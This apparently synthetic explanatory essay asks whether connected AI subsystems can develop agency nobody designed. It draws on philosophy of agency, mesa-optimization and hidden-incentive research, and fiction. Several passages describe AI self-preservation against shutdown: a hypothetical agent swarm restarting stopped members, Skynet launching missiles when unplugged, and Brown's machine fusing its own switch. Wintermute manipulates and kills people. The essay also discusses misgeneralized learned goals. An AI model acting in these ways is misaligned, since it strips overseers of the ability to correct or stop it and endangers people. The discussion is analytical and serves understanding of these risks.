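# Emergent and designed AI agency: can connected subsystems come to act as an agent that nobody designed?

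## What the question asks

Agency is the capacity of a system to act toward a goal and to change course when its actions stop working. People and animals have it, and engineers build some of it into machines. A chess program is a clear case of designed agency, because its programmers built every part of it to win at chess. Emergent agency would belong to a set of connected programs, none of them built to run the whole, that together began to behave as if they were pursuing a goal.

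Imagine an online shop that runs on four programs. One forecasts sales, one orders stock, one sets prices and one picks goods for the front page. One kettle sells well for a week, so the forecast rises, the warehouse fills with kettles and the kettle goes on the front page. When the manager takes it off, sales drop and stock piles up. The pricing program then cuts the price to clear the stock, sales recover, the forecast rises and the kettle returns to the front page. A newcomer who watched only the shop's behaviour might say that the shop wants to sell kettles. The question is whether the newcomer is right, given that nobody gave the shop that goal and none of the four programs has it.

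Biologists face the same puzzle with cells and organisms. Writing in *Biological Theory*, Watson (2023) starts from a modest notion of agency and considers how a whole can have more agency than its parts combined.

### Agency as a pattern of behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's influential account of goals starts from prediction. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. With the physical stance, we use its material and the laws of physics. With the design stance, we ignore the material and assume the thing will do what its maker intended, as we do with an alarm clock. With the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For Dennett, any system whose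 behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense.

The strategy works on many things. Dennett describes an electrician who protected a water pump by assuming that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes takes a second-best path. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) describes the general difficulty that every system with outputs fits some goal, even if only a trivial one. A rock, for example, can have the goal of rolling down a hill.

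*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) restricts the term "agent" to systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly blocks the water perfectly, but it isn't an agent under this definition because it would do nothing different if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit does qualify, since it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost.

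As a working definition that combines these ideas, an agent is a system whose behaviour an observer can predict well by treating it as pursuing a goal, and which changes its actions when their effects change.

The chess program meets both conditions. In Dennett's example, we can predict that it won't take your knight if doing so would lead to the loss of its rook, whereas trying to predict this by tracing the current through its chips would be hopeless. If a different arrangement of the pieces made the rook safe, the program might well take the knight. However, a program with the rules fixed in its code would keep playing ordinary chess if someone changed how bishops move.

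Researchers disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent. Dennett is willing to say that it turns off the boiler when it comes to believe that the room is warm enough. It does respond to circumstances, since it runs the boiler for longer if someone opens a window. But if the heater were replaced with a machine that cools, the thermostat would switch the machine on when the room fell below the set temperature and leave it running as the room got colder. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is one, because designers who knew about the new machine would have built a different thermostat. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, also exclude the thermostat because it cannot adapt. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a stricter account, faults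 it for comparing a reading with a setpoint without weighing what the reading means in the situation. On the working definition, the thermostat passes the prediction test in a small way but fails the adaptation test.

A river that meets a dam can look purposeful, because it backs up, rises, spills round the side and still reaches the sea. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, shows how easily such an appearance arises. A marble in a bowl returns to the bottom from many starting points and after many kinds of push, and this flexibility and persistence were the traditional signs of a goal. The philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that at least two independent variables govern the system. Bedau replies with a pendulum on a rubber band whose length varies with the temperature, which meets Nagel's requirement but still has no goal. After several more proposals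 and counterexamples, he blames the attempt to define goals without any reference to value.

Asking about effects at least separates the river from an agent. Suppose the gap beside the dam leads into a closed desert basin. The river would still flow through it, although a traveller with a map who wanted to reach the sea would avoid it. "Water runs downhill" predicts everything the river does. Supposing that the river wants to reach the sea adds only the false prediction that it would avoid the gap.

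So far the kettle shop resembles the marble. To learn more, we would have to change what its actions do. Suppose price cuts began to put buyers off because a cheap kettle looks like a bad one. If the pricing program kept cutting prices, the whole system would fail as the thermostat does. If the four programs instead came to promote kettles in a quite different way, the newcomer's guess would look much better. Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* explains why having a variety of ways to reach a goal matters. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. A physiological description is unlikely to reveal anything that unites those behaviours and sets them apart from the animal's others, but the goal of getting food does. A thermostat, with one sensor and one switch, has very few behaviours for a goal to unite.

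Watching a system without intervening will not settle such cases. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) points out that two systems may behave alike but differ greatly inside, and that circumstances may keep a system from doing all it can. Interventions, such as swapping the heater, solve part of this problem because they show what a system would do in conditions it has not yet met.

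### Why agency comes in degrees

Each part of the definition is a matter of degree. Miehling and colleagues divide agency into three abilities and rank the levels of each. Choosing actions ranges from reacting in a fixed way to the current input, to using a remembered state, to acting on flexible knowledge. Knowledge of outcomes ranges from knowing only correlations, to knowing what an intervention would do, to imagining what would have happened otherwise. Adaptation ranges from adjusting to context, to revising one's own parameters after success or failure, to changing strategy altogether. They place a self-driving car in the middle of the first two scales and a human at the top of all three.

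Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, prefer to describe agency as a profile of capacities rather than a level on a single scale. The seven capacities are representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy, and a system can be strong in one and weak in another. A sponge larva cannot plan, but it swims toward light, dodges threats and finds a place to anchor. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room also has these capacities only to a low degree. Chai and Railton argue that both differ in kind from a grain of sand in a current, even when the grain follows a similar path.

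A harder problem is that any such grading depends on choices made beforehand. Abel and colleagues list four: where the system's boundary lies, which causal variables count, what makes a goal meaningful, and which changes of behaviour qualify as adaptation. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a numerical measure based on Dennett's idea, but *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no such measure is objective, because it captures only how well a model fits a system. Some answers are still better than others, because some models predict far better than their rivals. But a claim of agency is incomplete unless it specifies the system and the goal. For connected programs, the boundary is in dispute. The shop might be four programs, the programs and a manager, or all of these and the customers.

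Some theorists define agency more strictly than the working definition does. *A Matter of Time* (2026) holds that a system which only restores itself after a disturbance lacks agency in the strong sense, because it need not anticipate anything. It also warns against reducing goal-directedness to a target set by an outside designer. Most current AI would struggle to meet that standard, since people set its tasks. Miehling and colleagues require only that a system be free to choose how it pursues its goals, and that weaker requirement suits a question about what connected programs will do.

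### Parts, wholes and two kinds of emergence

Wholes often have properties that none of their parts has. Chalmers (2002) notes in *Varieties of Emergence* that if this were enough for emergence, filing cabinets and decks of cards would have many emergent properties. Philosophers therefore distinguish two narrower ideas of emergence.

Weak emergence is the more modest kind. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) defines it for a system whose parts follow known rules. A state of the whole system is weakly emergent if it can be derived from those rules and the external conditions, but only by simulation. The paper's main illustration is the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway, which runs on a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. Its only rules are that a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell dies if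 fewer than two or more than three were. Some patterns grow for ever, and the only known way to find out whether the R pentomino, a certain pattern of five living cells, does so is to run the game. It settles down after 1,103 steps, inside an area of 51 by 109 cells, and this outcome is weakly emergent because it follows from the rules but could not be worked out without running them.

Strong emergence is a much larger claim. In Chalmers's definition, a phenomenon is strongly emergent when truths about it do not follow, even in principle, from truths about the lower level, so nature would need further fundamental laws to cover it. Chalmers believes consciousness is the only clear case. Bedau criticizes a version in which the whole has its own causal powers over the parts. He grants that it is logically possible but finds it "uncomfortably like magic" and sees no science that uses it.

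Chalmers and Bedau also define weak emergence somewhat differently. Chalmers defines it by surprise, so it depends partly on the observer. Bedau insists that it concerns which derivations exist, and that even a calculator of unlimited power would have to run the simulation. Some critics reply that his notion is still about knowledge rather than the world. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* traces this objection to the central place he gives to what one cannot derive. The dispute matters little for predicting a network of programs, because on either view the designer learns what the whole network does by running or watching it.

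Emergent agency requires only weak emergence. The kettle loop follows, step by step, from four pieces of code, their data and the behaviour of customers. If a larger network came to pursue a goal in the sense defined above, that would also follow from its parts and their interaction. Kim (2024), in *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?*, objects that talk of emergence mystifies AI, and compares attributing human-like agency to neural networks with personifying the growth of crystals. The objection is fair against strong emergence, but it has less force against a definition of agency in terms of prediction and adaptation. That definition does not imply a mind, and a crystal would not meet it.

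### What agency does not include

Intelligence is easily confused with agency. Chai and Railton observe that programs which recognise images or identify protein structures do not usually count as agents, because they take no actions beyond their predictions. The sponge larva is the opposite case, with agency but little intelligence. The two may still be connected. Chai and Railton argue that intelligence evolved through acting and learning from the results, whereas Abel and colleagues consider the relation poorly understood.

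Consciousness is separate from agency. A system is conscious, in Chalmers's phrase, when there is "something it is like to be that system", and the definition of agency does not refer to experience. Agency does not imply hostility either, though fiction often joins the two, as with Skynet in the *Terminator* films. Kenton and colleagues mention two ways a system can do harm without malice. Goal-directed behaviour can go wrong in conditions that the designers did not foresee, and quite different goals may each give a system reason to acquire resources or preserve itself.

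AI researchers also use the word "emergent" for two things that lie outside the subject because they happen within a single model, not between parts. One is the appearance of new abilities, sometimes suddenly, as language models grow larger. Kim reports the view that these jumps reflect the choice of benchmark more than any property of the models. The other is "emergent misalignment", which can follow when engineers fine-tune a model, or train it further on a small specialised set of examples. A narrow fault in those examples, such as insecure computer code, leads the model to behave badly on unrelated subjects.

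### Language-model agents and why the answer matters

Many of the connected subsystems are now language models. A language model predicts the next fragment of a text, and by doing this repeatedly it produces answers, plans or computer code. It is a neural network, a large mathematical function that engineers adjust during training. A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop with tools and memory. The model writes an instruction, a tool such as a web browser or a program runner carries it out, the result goes back into the model's input, and the loop continues until the task is done.

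Developers connect several agents by letting them pass messages, share files or hand one another parts of a task. A person usually gives the first instruction and may approve certain steps. A swarm is a group of many language-model agents that run in parallel and can exchange messages. Swarms differ from the shop because each member is already an agent to some degree. The open question is whether the group has a goal beyond those of its members. Chai and Railton allow that an organised group can consist of agents and also be capable of agency itself.

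Miehling and colleagues argue that AI developers concentrate on individual models and therefore underestimate both the capabilities and the risks of connected agents. Their position paper proposes mechanisms by which agency could arise in the system as a whole, but does not show that it has. An ordinary case is enough to show the weaker point that sound parts do not guarantee a sound whole. An engineer who tested the shop's four programs one by one would pass them all, because the forecast is accurate, the orders match the forecast, the prices clear the stock and the front page shows what sells. These tests would miss the loop, which exists only when all four programs run together.

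What the engineer should do next depends on whether the whole system is an agent. If the shop has only a feedback loop, cutting one connection will stop the loop, but if it has a goal, it would adapt to the cut and the kettles would come back by another route.

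## Designed, selected and emergent agency

If the shop did turn out to be pursuing kettle sales, the engineer would want to know where the goal came from. If a programmer wrote it into the pricing program, someone can delete it. If no line of code contains it, the engineer has to find what produced it, and replacing one program may not be enough to remove it.

The common distinction between designed and emergent agency combines two independent questions. The first is how the goal arose. Someone may have specified it, a process such as training or evolution may have favoured it, or neither may be true. The second is whether the goal belongs to a single part or to the whole system. For example, a trained neural network and an ant colony both owe their goals to selection, but the network can serve as one part of a larger system, whereas the colony is a whole made up of thousands of insects.

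| How the goal got there | The goal sits in one part | The goal sits in the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody wrote it in | Chess engine | Firm, so far as its founders set its aims |
| Training, evolution or competition favoured it | Model trained by reinforcement learning | Ant colony; firm, so far as competition shapes its aims |
| Neither | No clear example | Group of connected AI agents, if it pursues a goal that nobody gave it and no process favoured |

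Emergent agency covers the two lower cells in the right column, so the agency of an ant colony is both selected and emergent. A group of AI agents could belong in any cell in that column. If a user gives the whole group a task, the goal is designed. If a company tries many teams of agents and keeps the best performers, selection may give the surviving teams goals that nobody assigned. If the kettle shop had a goal, it would belong in the bottom right cell.

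Which column a system belongs in depends on where we draw its boundary. A chess engine is in the left column only because we treat it as one unit, though it has parts, such as a routine that lists legal moves and another that scores positions. The rows record how a system acquired its goal, not whether anyone wanted it to have that goal. A company that trains a network to win a game wants it to pursue winning, but no programmer writes that pursuit into the network.

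### How training produces a goal

Reinforcement learning is a method in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to make rewarded actions more likely. For example, a neural network might be trained to find its way through mazes. The programmers give it one point for reaching a door and nothing otherwise, but they write no instructions for finding doors. The network's internal numbers start out random, and so do its moves. When it happens to reach a door, the training algorithm slightly adjusts the numbers to make the moves in that run more likely. Because the mazes differ, changes that help in only one are soon undone, while changes that help in most of them, such as those that make the network detect a door and move closer to it, build up. When training ends, the programmers switch off the reward, but the network still heads for doors because that tendency is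 now stored in its internal numbers.

However, the network may be heading for something else that always accompanied doors. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of training mazes in which every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red then earn the same reward, so training favours neither goal. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the network may go to the red objects with great skill.

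"Risks from Learned Optimization" (Hubinger et al., 2019) supplied much of the vocabulary for the subject. It separates what a system is optimised for from what the system itself optimises. A designer optimises a bottle cap to keep water in, but the cap does not search for ways to do so. A system counts as an optimiser only if it searches internally through actions or plans for those that score well by some standard stored inside it. If training produces a network that does this, the paper calls the network a "mesa-optimizer", or learned optimiser. It uses the term for the whole network, not for a small agent that emerges inside it. Because the network as a whole runs the search, it stays in the left-hand column of the table.

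Why would training favour a search over a set of fixed habits? Hubinger and colleagues answer with a toy model. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of options still open. Training has P bits to spend, and the network will face N situations that each need a different policy. Suppose the network can do x bits of searching at the moment of action, and that building this ability costs f(x) bits of training. Each situation then receives

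(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. Training has to spread its effort over all N situations, whereas the network can aim its own search at the one in front of it. Take invented numbers: P is 1,000, and an ability to search worth 20 bits costs 400. With 10 situations, fixed habits receive 100 bits each, while the searching network receives only 60 + 20 = 80. With 1,000 situations, habits receive 1 bit each and the searching network gets 20.6. The balance tips at 20 situations.

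Pressure toward simple solutions also favours search, because a general procedure for solving mazes takes up less room than a list of every turn in a long maze. But some tasks, such as noughts and crosses, need only a few rules, and a penalty on slow answers favours ready-made rules over search. Training also proceeds by small improvements, so it might never reach a full search procedure if half of one is no better than none.

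Hubinger and colleagues offered all this as theory. They gave no example of a trained network that had become an optimiser without anyone designing it as one, and they expected this mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. They compared training with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced people who sometimes choose not to have children, though they called this only an evocative analogy.

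Researchers have since found part of what the theory predicted. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network had no built-in planning routine or explicit model of how moves change the board, and the researchers tested whether it still formed plans, evaluated them and acted on them. They trained very simple classifiers to read from the network's internal activity whether a box would later leave each square, and in which direction. These classifiers did far better than similar ones that saw only the board, which suggests that the information was already in the network. The decoded plans changed sensibly before a move, for example by switching to a longer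 route when a short one proved blocked. The researchers could also steer the network's behavior by editing a plan inside it.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the inside of the same kind of network. They found 59 internal channels that hold the plan, mostly as directions in which a box or the player will move from a given square. The network extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a path meets an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases its last few steps. Clearing what the 59 plan channels carried over from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, against 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Clearing a random 37 of the plan channels still lowered the rate by 41.3%, so the difference in number does not explain the gap. The results held in four other networks that the team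 trained separately, though the team could not interpret 21 channels in the main one.

So training can produce a planner that nobody wrote. In both studies, though, the network planned toward the goal that the reward specified, so neither shows a learned goal drifting away from the intended one. The designers also chose an architecture that repeats its computation several times before each move, which allows for planning. Two works from 2026 make broader claims than this evidence supports. *Deep Learning for Physicists* holds that learned optimisation can arise in any flexible model trained in the usual way, including a next-word predictor, and *Institutional AI* calls it likely in capable systems. Both passages give reasons much like those of 2019, and neither reports a test.

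### Hidden incentives

Selection can also come from outside a program's own learning. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, using programs that were tiny even for the time. They began with a concern about recommendation systems. A system scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by making better predictions, but also by changing its users, or driving some away, until those who remain are easier to predict. They call such an incentive "hidden" when a learning program behaves as if the incentive did not exist.

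To find out what activates such an incentive, the researchers had a program play the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. In each round it either cooperates or defects. Defecting gains half a point in the current round but loses a full point in the next, so a program that always defects averages minus half a point, while one that always cooperates averages zero. The researchers set the program to learn from the current reward alone, which should lead it to defect every time. They wanted it to defect, because cooperation represented giving up reward now to influence one's own future inputs. Ordinary learning algorithms passed the test by almost always defecting.

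Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training. Many copies of the program learn side by side. At regular intervals, the loop overwrites the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, then slightly alters settings such as learning speed. The rewards in the game stayed the same, and each copy still learned only from the current round. But if a copy happened to cooperate often, it had usually cooperated in the round before, which earned it a higher reward than the defectors. The loop then copied it over a defector. With large populations, cooperation often spread until the programs failed the test.

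A second test gave the same result without any game. The program had to guess two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best guess for both was zero. If it guessed more than 0.5 for one of them, the other became perfectly predictable in the next round. Programs trained by ordinary learning kept guessing zero, while population-based training often produced programs that made a worse guess in one round to make the next round easier.

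The outer loop takes account of later rewards than the programs do, but this explains only part of the cooperation, which appeared even when the loop acted after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the loop also responds to a correlation: a program that cooperates now probably cooperated just before, and is now receiving the benefit. They tested each explanation separately. A different outer loop, which added up rewards over an interval, produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one round. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, had no outer loop and still cooperated 80–90% of the time in three runs out of five. It tended to repeat its last action, so its estimates mixed up the reward for cooperating now with the reward for having cooperated before.

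They also built a toy news site, where showing an article raised a reader's interest in its topic and readers who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Recommenders trained with the outer loop became accurate sooner, but they also changed the readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that level, the outer loop was associated with less change than ordinary training.

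One remedy was to keep moving the programs between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of a cooperative move went to a different program. This brought cooperation close to normal in the two simple tests, although cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with ten programs. The remedy did not work well on the news site. Krueger and colleagues had built the effect on readers into that site, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real recommenders have such an effect or exploit it. It does show that adding a routine tuning procedure can make a program behave quite differently, even if its reward stays the same.

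It is hard to say which part of this experiment is far-sighted. The player's policy in the dilemma is a single number that determines its chance of defecting, and its learning rule ignores the future. No copy contains anything like a plan. If cooperation stopped producing better results, the outer loop would stop spreading it, so the loop and the population together do better on the test of adaptation than any one copy does. Kenton and colleagues similarly counted a thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it. The kettle shop could easily acquire such a loop if its owner ran the pricing program in twenty towns and every month copied the settings from the most profitable towns to the least profitable. A version that wins future sales by changing what customers expect to pay would spread, even though nobody had asked for it and the program used only today's stock to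 set prices.

### New abilities and new goals

In the right-hand column, where a whole has agency that its parts lack, it helps to separate what the whole can do from what it pursues. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) calls these emergent capabilities and emergent goals. Its main example is a termite colony. A single termite may be unable to build a mound, but the colony builds one well, so building is an emergent capability. It would also be unreasonable to treat a single termite as having the goal of building a mound, but attributing that goal to the colony predicts much of what it does. The goal is therefore emergent, though evolution may have favoured it by keeping the colonies that built well.

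Emergent capabilities and emergent goals can each occur without the other. Hammond and colleagues describe three narrow programs: one plans research, one predicts the properties of molecules and one works out how to make new chemicals. Connected in a loop of trial and revision, they might design dangerous compounds that none could design alone. That would be a new capability, but the goal could still come entirely from the person who started the loop. As an example of an emergent goal, Hammond and colleagues describe moderation bots on a social network. Each bot only raises engagement or filters out content that users dislike, but together they could steadily push users' political views in one direction.

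The bots are hypothetical, and a steady political drift is not in itself a goal. Hammond and colleagues follow Dennett in asking only whether attributing a goal to a system helps predict its behavior, but an agent must also adapt. We would have some reason to attribute a goal to the bots if the network's owners blocked one source of the drift and the bots began to produce the same drift by other means.

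When Hammond and colleagues wrote, they knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents, and they called their discussion necessarily speculative. The closest example they could cite was a swarm of simple robots, modelled on termites, that built large structures without a central coordinator. The robots' ability to coordinate was emergent, but their goal was not, since engineers had made them for construction. Hammond and colleagues suggest that software agents might form a higher-level agent more easily than animals do, partly because they can easily share information and copy themselves. They distinguish this from cases where a single agent learns to use tools because it has to compete with others, which often go by the same name. They attribute those cases to selection on the individual, which places them in the left-hand column.

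### Does the word "emergence" explain anything?

Some critics think the word "emergent" does more harm than good. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and human reasoning, made this objection in *The Futility of Emergence* (2007). He argues that "arising from the interaction of many low-level elements", taken literally, describes everything larger than a quark. Calling a market crash emergent is therefore about as informative as saying that it is not a quark. People who hear that intelligence is emergent feel that they have learned something, he argues, but they can't predict anything they couldn't predict before. As a test, he proposes deleting "emergent" from the sentence, or replacing it with "magical", and checking whether any information is lost. He accepts the verb "emerges" in the claim that chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms, because a detailed theory of those interactions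 follows.

*Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, a forum post, argues that the word "emergence" at least narrows the search for an explanation. A programmer who learns that a sorting method is recursive, meaning that it applies itself to smaller pieces of the problem, still can't write it but knows what kind of method to look for. Similarly, calling consciousness an emergent property of the brain rules out the idea that single neurons are slightly conscious. One commenter objected that, on this definition, even a brain's weighing more than a kilogram would be emergent, a difficulty that Chalmers illustrated with filing cabinets.

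*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) sets out what a claim of emergence must contain. The claim needs a simpler description of the whole that predicts its behaviour without tracking every part. For systems that learn or evolve, it must also name the local mechanism that produces this behaviour. In flocking, one of the paper's examples, each bird keeps its distance from its neighbours, matches their direction and stays close to the group, and the flock as a whole avoids obstacles. In stigmergy, another example, insects leave chemical traces that prompt other insects to act, and the colony gathers resources efficiently. A report that the flock or the colony does something impressive would not be enough to support a claim of emergence.

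This standard answers Yudkowsky's objection. "The shop's interest in kettles is emergent" fails his test because removing "emergent" loses nothing. It is more informative to say that the shop keeps returning to kettles because its forecasting program treats front-page sales as demand, which specifies both the level and the mechanism. If this explanation is right, the shop will return to kettles less once the forecast leaves out sales that came from the front page. An engineer could check this in a week.

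Krakauer and colleagues also observe that people rarely call engineered systems emergent, because somebody designed or trained them to behave as they do. They contrast this with quartz, which produces a voltage under pressure although no design, learning or selection aimed at that. Quartz has no goal, but the contrast matches the rows of the table. The more directly a process selected for a goal, the less "emergent" adds to "selected". The term is most informative at the bottom right, where the only explanation is how the parts interact.

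### When the builder sees it coming

Agency that the builder foresees but does not want is harder to place in the table. Suppose a company connects fifty language-model agents that depend on one another's work. From earlier trials, its engineers expect that the group will start to keep itself running, for instance by restarting any member that someone shuts down, although nobody has instructed any agent to do this. Hammond and colleagues similarly suggest that agents that rely on one another could acquire self-preservation as a collective goal. The engineers go ahead anyway because the group works quickly. Did they design its tendency to keep itself running?

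The group's drive to protect itself is emergent, even though it surprised nobody at the company, because designed agency requires that the builders meant the system to have the goal. There is a case for calling the drive designed, since the engineers chose which agents to connect and how, knew what would result, and could have chosen otherwise. If knowingly assembling the cause of something counts as building it, they built this. But expecting a result is different from meaning it. If the group had never started to protect itself, engineers who had meant it to do so would have seen a fault and added code to correct it, whereas these engineers would have been relieved. Similarly, a goal that a programmer writes in is designed, even if the programmer is astonished by what the system does to reach it.

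This does not excuse the engineers, because how a goal arose is a separate question from who must answer for it. A company that foresaw the danger may deserve more blame than one that did not. Kim wants legal analysis to turn from "the elusive notion of emergent agency" to the human causes behind an AI system. Those causes may involve many people and be far removed from the eventual harm. Her approach is useful when people offer "it emerged" as an excuse, but an engineer who has to stop the group restarting its members still needs to know that there is no instruction they can delete to prevent it.

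Whether agency is emergent, selected or designed can also change as people respond to what they find. Suppose the kettle shop did have a goal, and the manager noticed it, liked the profits and left it alone. The goal would still have arisen without a designer. If the manager then opened ten shops with slightly different connections between the programs and closed those that sold the fewest kettles, the manager would be selecting among whole shops. If the manager instead copied the original connections into a new shop to give it the same goal, that shop's agency would be designed, even though it ran the same code as the first.

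## Skynet, Gibson's AIs and other machine minds in fiction

The engineer at the kettle shop has to work out where a goal came from, but writers of fiction about machines that acquire a will of their own usually tell us who built the machine, what the builders wanted from it and what happened on the day it changed. This makes their stories useful as thought experiments about designed and emergent agency, although they prove nothing about real machines. In several of the best-known stories, the designers gave the machine more of its goal than people tend to remember.

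### Skynet's three origins

The first film, *The Terminator* (1984), covers Skynet's history in a few lines of dialogue. Kyle Reese, a soldier from 2029, says the American military had a network of defence computers "hooked into everything, trusted to run it all". The network became intelligent in a new way, began to see all people as a threat, including those it was supposed to defend, and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. Reese mentions no attempt to switch it off, so nothing in his account suggests that Skynet was trying to prevent its own shutdown.

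Skynet may still have been pursuing the goal its builders gave it. A defence network has to identify threats and remove them, and Skynet may have done that with a disastrous idea of what counts as a threat. On this reading, the builders supplied the weapons and the goal, and only the intelligence was unplanned.

*Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) gives Skynet a more detailed history and a different motive. Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997 and takes over strategic defence from human commanders. It learns rapidly and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to shut it down. Skynet then launches missiles at Russia, expecting the Russian counterattack to kill its enemies in the United States. The film-review site Filmsite describes the launch as retaliation against being unplugged. Skynet's designers gave it the power to act but did not design its self-awareness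 or its will to survive, and no character explains how a system that had learned to run a defence network came to care about its own existence.

In the second film, Skynet's design also has no original inventor. Miles Dyson, the engineer whose processor makes Skynet possible, got his ideas from the damaged chip of a Terminator that Skynet had sent back from the future. Skynet's agency still isn't emergent, because Dyson's company builds the system deliberately, even if it is copying a machine that it doesn't understand.

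By *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003), Skynet has become software that spreads across the internet disguised as a virus. The military, unaware that the virus is Skynet, orders Skynet to remove it, and Skynet seizes control of the military's machines. The heroes look for a central computer to destroy but find that none exists, because Skynet runs on thousands of servers around the world.

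This version looks most like a network coming to life, but Skynet was a single program that copied itself and its goal onto the servers, rather than an agent that formed when they were connected. The connections extended Skynet's reach and made it hard to destroy. The kettle shop is different because its loop needs four programs that do different things, whereas Skynet would be the same agent on a single large computer.

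### What Gibson's AIs were built to do

The text of William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) contradicts the novel's reputation as the story of a mind that arises from a computer network. The Gizmodo article *The Unexpected Places Where Artificial Intelligence Will Emerge*, for example, describes the first AI in the novel as "born out of the substance of cyberspace itself".

Cyberspace, which Gibson also calls the matrix, is a shared visual space that represents the data in the world's computers. When the plot begins, companies already own AIs, and a police force named after the computing pioneer Alan Turing will destroy any AI that tries to make itself more intelligent. A family company, Tessier-Ashpool, owns two AIs. Wintermute, in Berne, makes decisions and acts on the outside world. Neuromancer, in Rio de Janeiro, has a stable personality and can store copies of dead people.

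Wintermute wants to unite with Neuromancer, but built-in locks prevent this, and opening them takes a code word that Wintermute cannot know. It therefore recruits people. It builds a new personality, Armitage, in the mind of a traumatised soldier called Corto, and uses him to hire a hacker named Case and a bodyguard named Molly. It also speaks to Case directly, posing as people he knows, and tells him that improvising is its greatest talent. When Armitage later breaks down and Corto's personality returns, Wintermute kills him by letting his lifeboat launch with the hatch open. Wintermute is plainly an agent under the working definition, because an observer could make sense of nearly everything it does by assuming that it was trying to merge with Neuromancer, and because it keeps changing its methods as they fail.

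Wintermute itself doesn't know where its goal came from. When Case asks what will become of them all, it compares itself to a salmon swimming upstream: "I'm under compulsion myself. And I don't know why." Near the end, Case infers that Marie-France Tessier, who commissioned both AIs, must have built the compulsion into Wintermute. Her daughter 3Jane also suspects that the two AIs grew out of capacities that her mother had secretly ordered. Marie-France had wanted the AIs to make the company's decisions while the family lived on as parts of a larger whole, like bees in a hive. Her husband rejected this plan and killed her before she could explain the compulsion. If Case is right, the salmon comparison is slightly misleading, because a person gave Wintermute its drive, while a salmon's drive evolved.

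Neuromancer does not share the goal of merging, which it regards as a kind of death. It tries to keep Case in a simulated world with his dead girlfriend. The two parts merge because one was built to want it and because people break the locks from outside.

The best candidate for emergence comes after the merger, and Gibson gives it less than a page. The new mind tells Case that it is the matrix, "the sum total of the works". When Case asks whether Marie-France had wanted this, it replies, "She couldn't imagine what I'd be like." It spends its time talking to its own kind, and has found one such mind in the Centauri system. Neither Wintermute nor Neuromancer had shown any interest in such contact. If this is a new goal, it is emergent, because Marie-France designed the merger but not what the merged mind would want.

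The popular reading therefore confuses what the mind became with its origin. The sequels may have encouraged this. Kris Yotam's wiki entry *Mona Lisa Overdrive*, on the third novel, dates the matrix's sentience to the end of *Neuromancer*. That fits the merged mind's claim to be the matrix, but the mind still came from the union of two machines that a company had built.

The merged mind later breaks into pieces. In *Count Zero* (1986), set seven years later, beings that resemble the gods of Haitian vodou appear in the matrix and bargain with people. Another fragment, in the abandoned Tessier-Ashpool computers in orbit, makes boxes of found objects that collectors on Earth buy as art. In *Mona Lisa Overdrive* (1988), one of the vodou spirits explains that the mind was briefly unified but broke apart once it became aware of the other mind, and that the pieces took vodou forms because these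 were best suited to dealing with humans. Across the three novels, a designed agent becomes part of a larger one, which then breaks up into several agents that nobody planned.

*Neuromancer* also shows how hard it is to tell whose goal a machine is serving. The Flatline, the recorded mind of a dead hacker, tells Case that he cannot see how to distinguish a move by the parent company from one the AI makes on its own. Case thinks of large corporations as organisms that would survive the assassination of a dozen executives, because others would take their places and the company's memory would remain intact. The novel therefore includes the idea of a whole that outlives and directs its parts, but Case applies it to companies rather than to cyberspace.

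### Minds made by connection

Three older stories come closer to the popular idea. Fredric Brown's "Answer" (1954) begins with an engineer soldering the last connection between the computers of ninety-six billion planets. His colleague asks the new machine whether there is a God, and it replies that there is one now. The engineer leaps for the switch, but a bolt of lightning kills him and fuses the switch shut. The builders wanted a single machine that would combine all knowledge and answer questions, so the whole is still designed. They did not plan its power over lightning or its determination to stay on, and Brown doesn't explain either.

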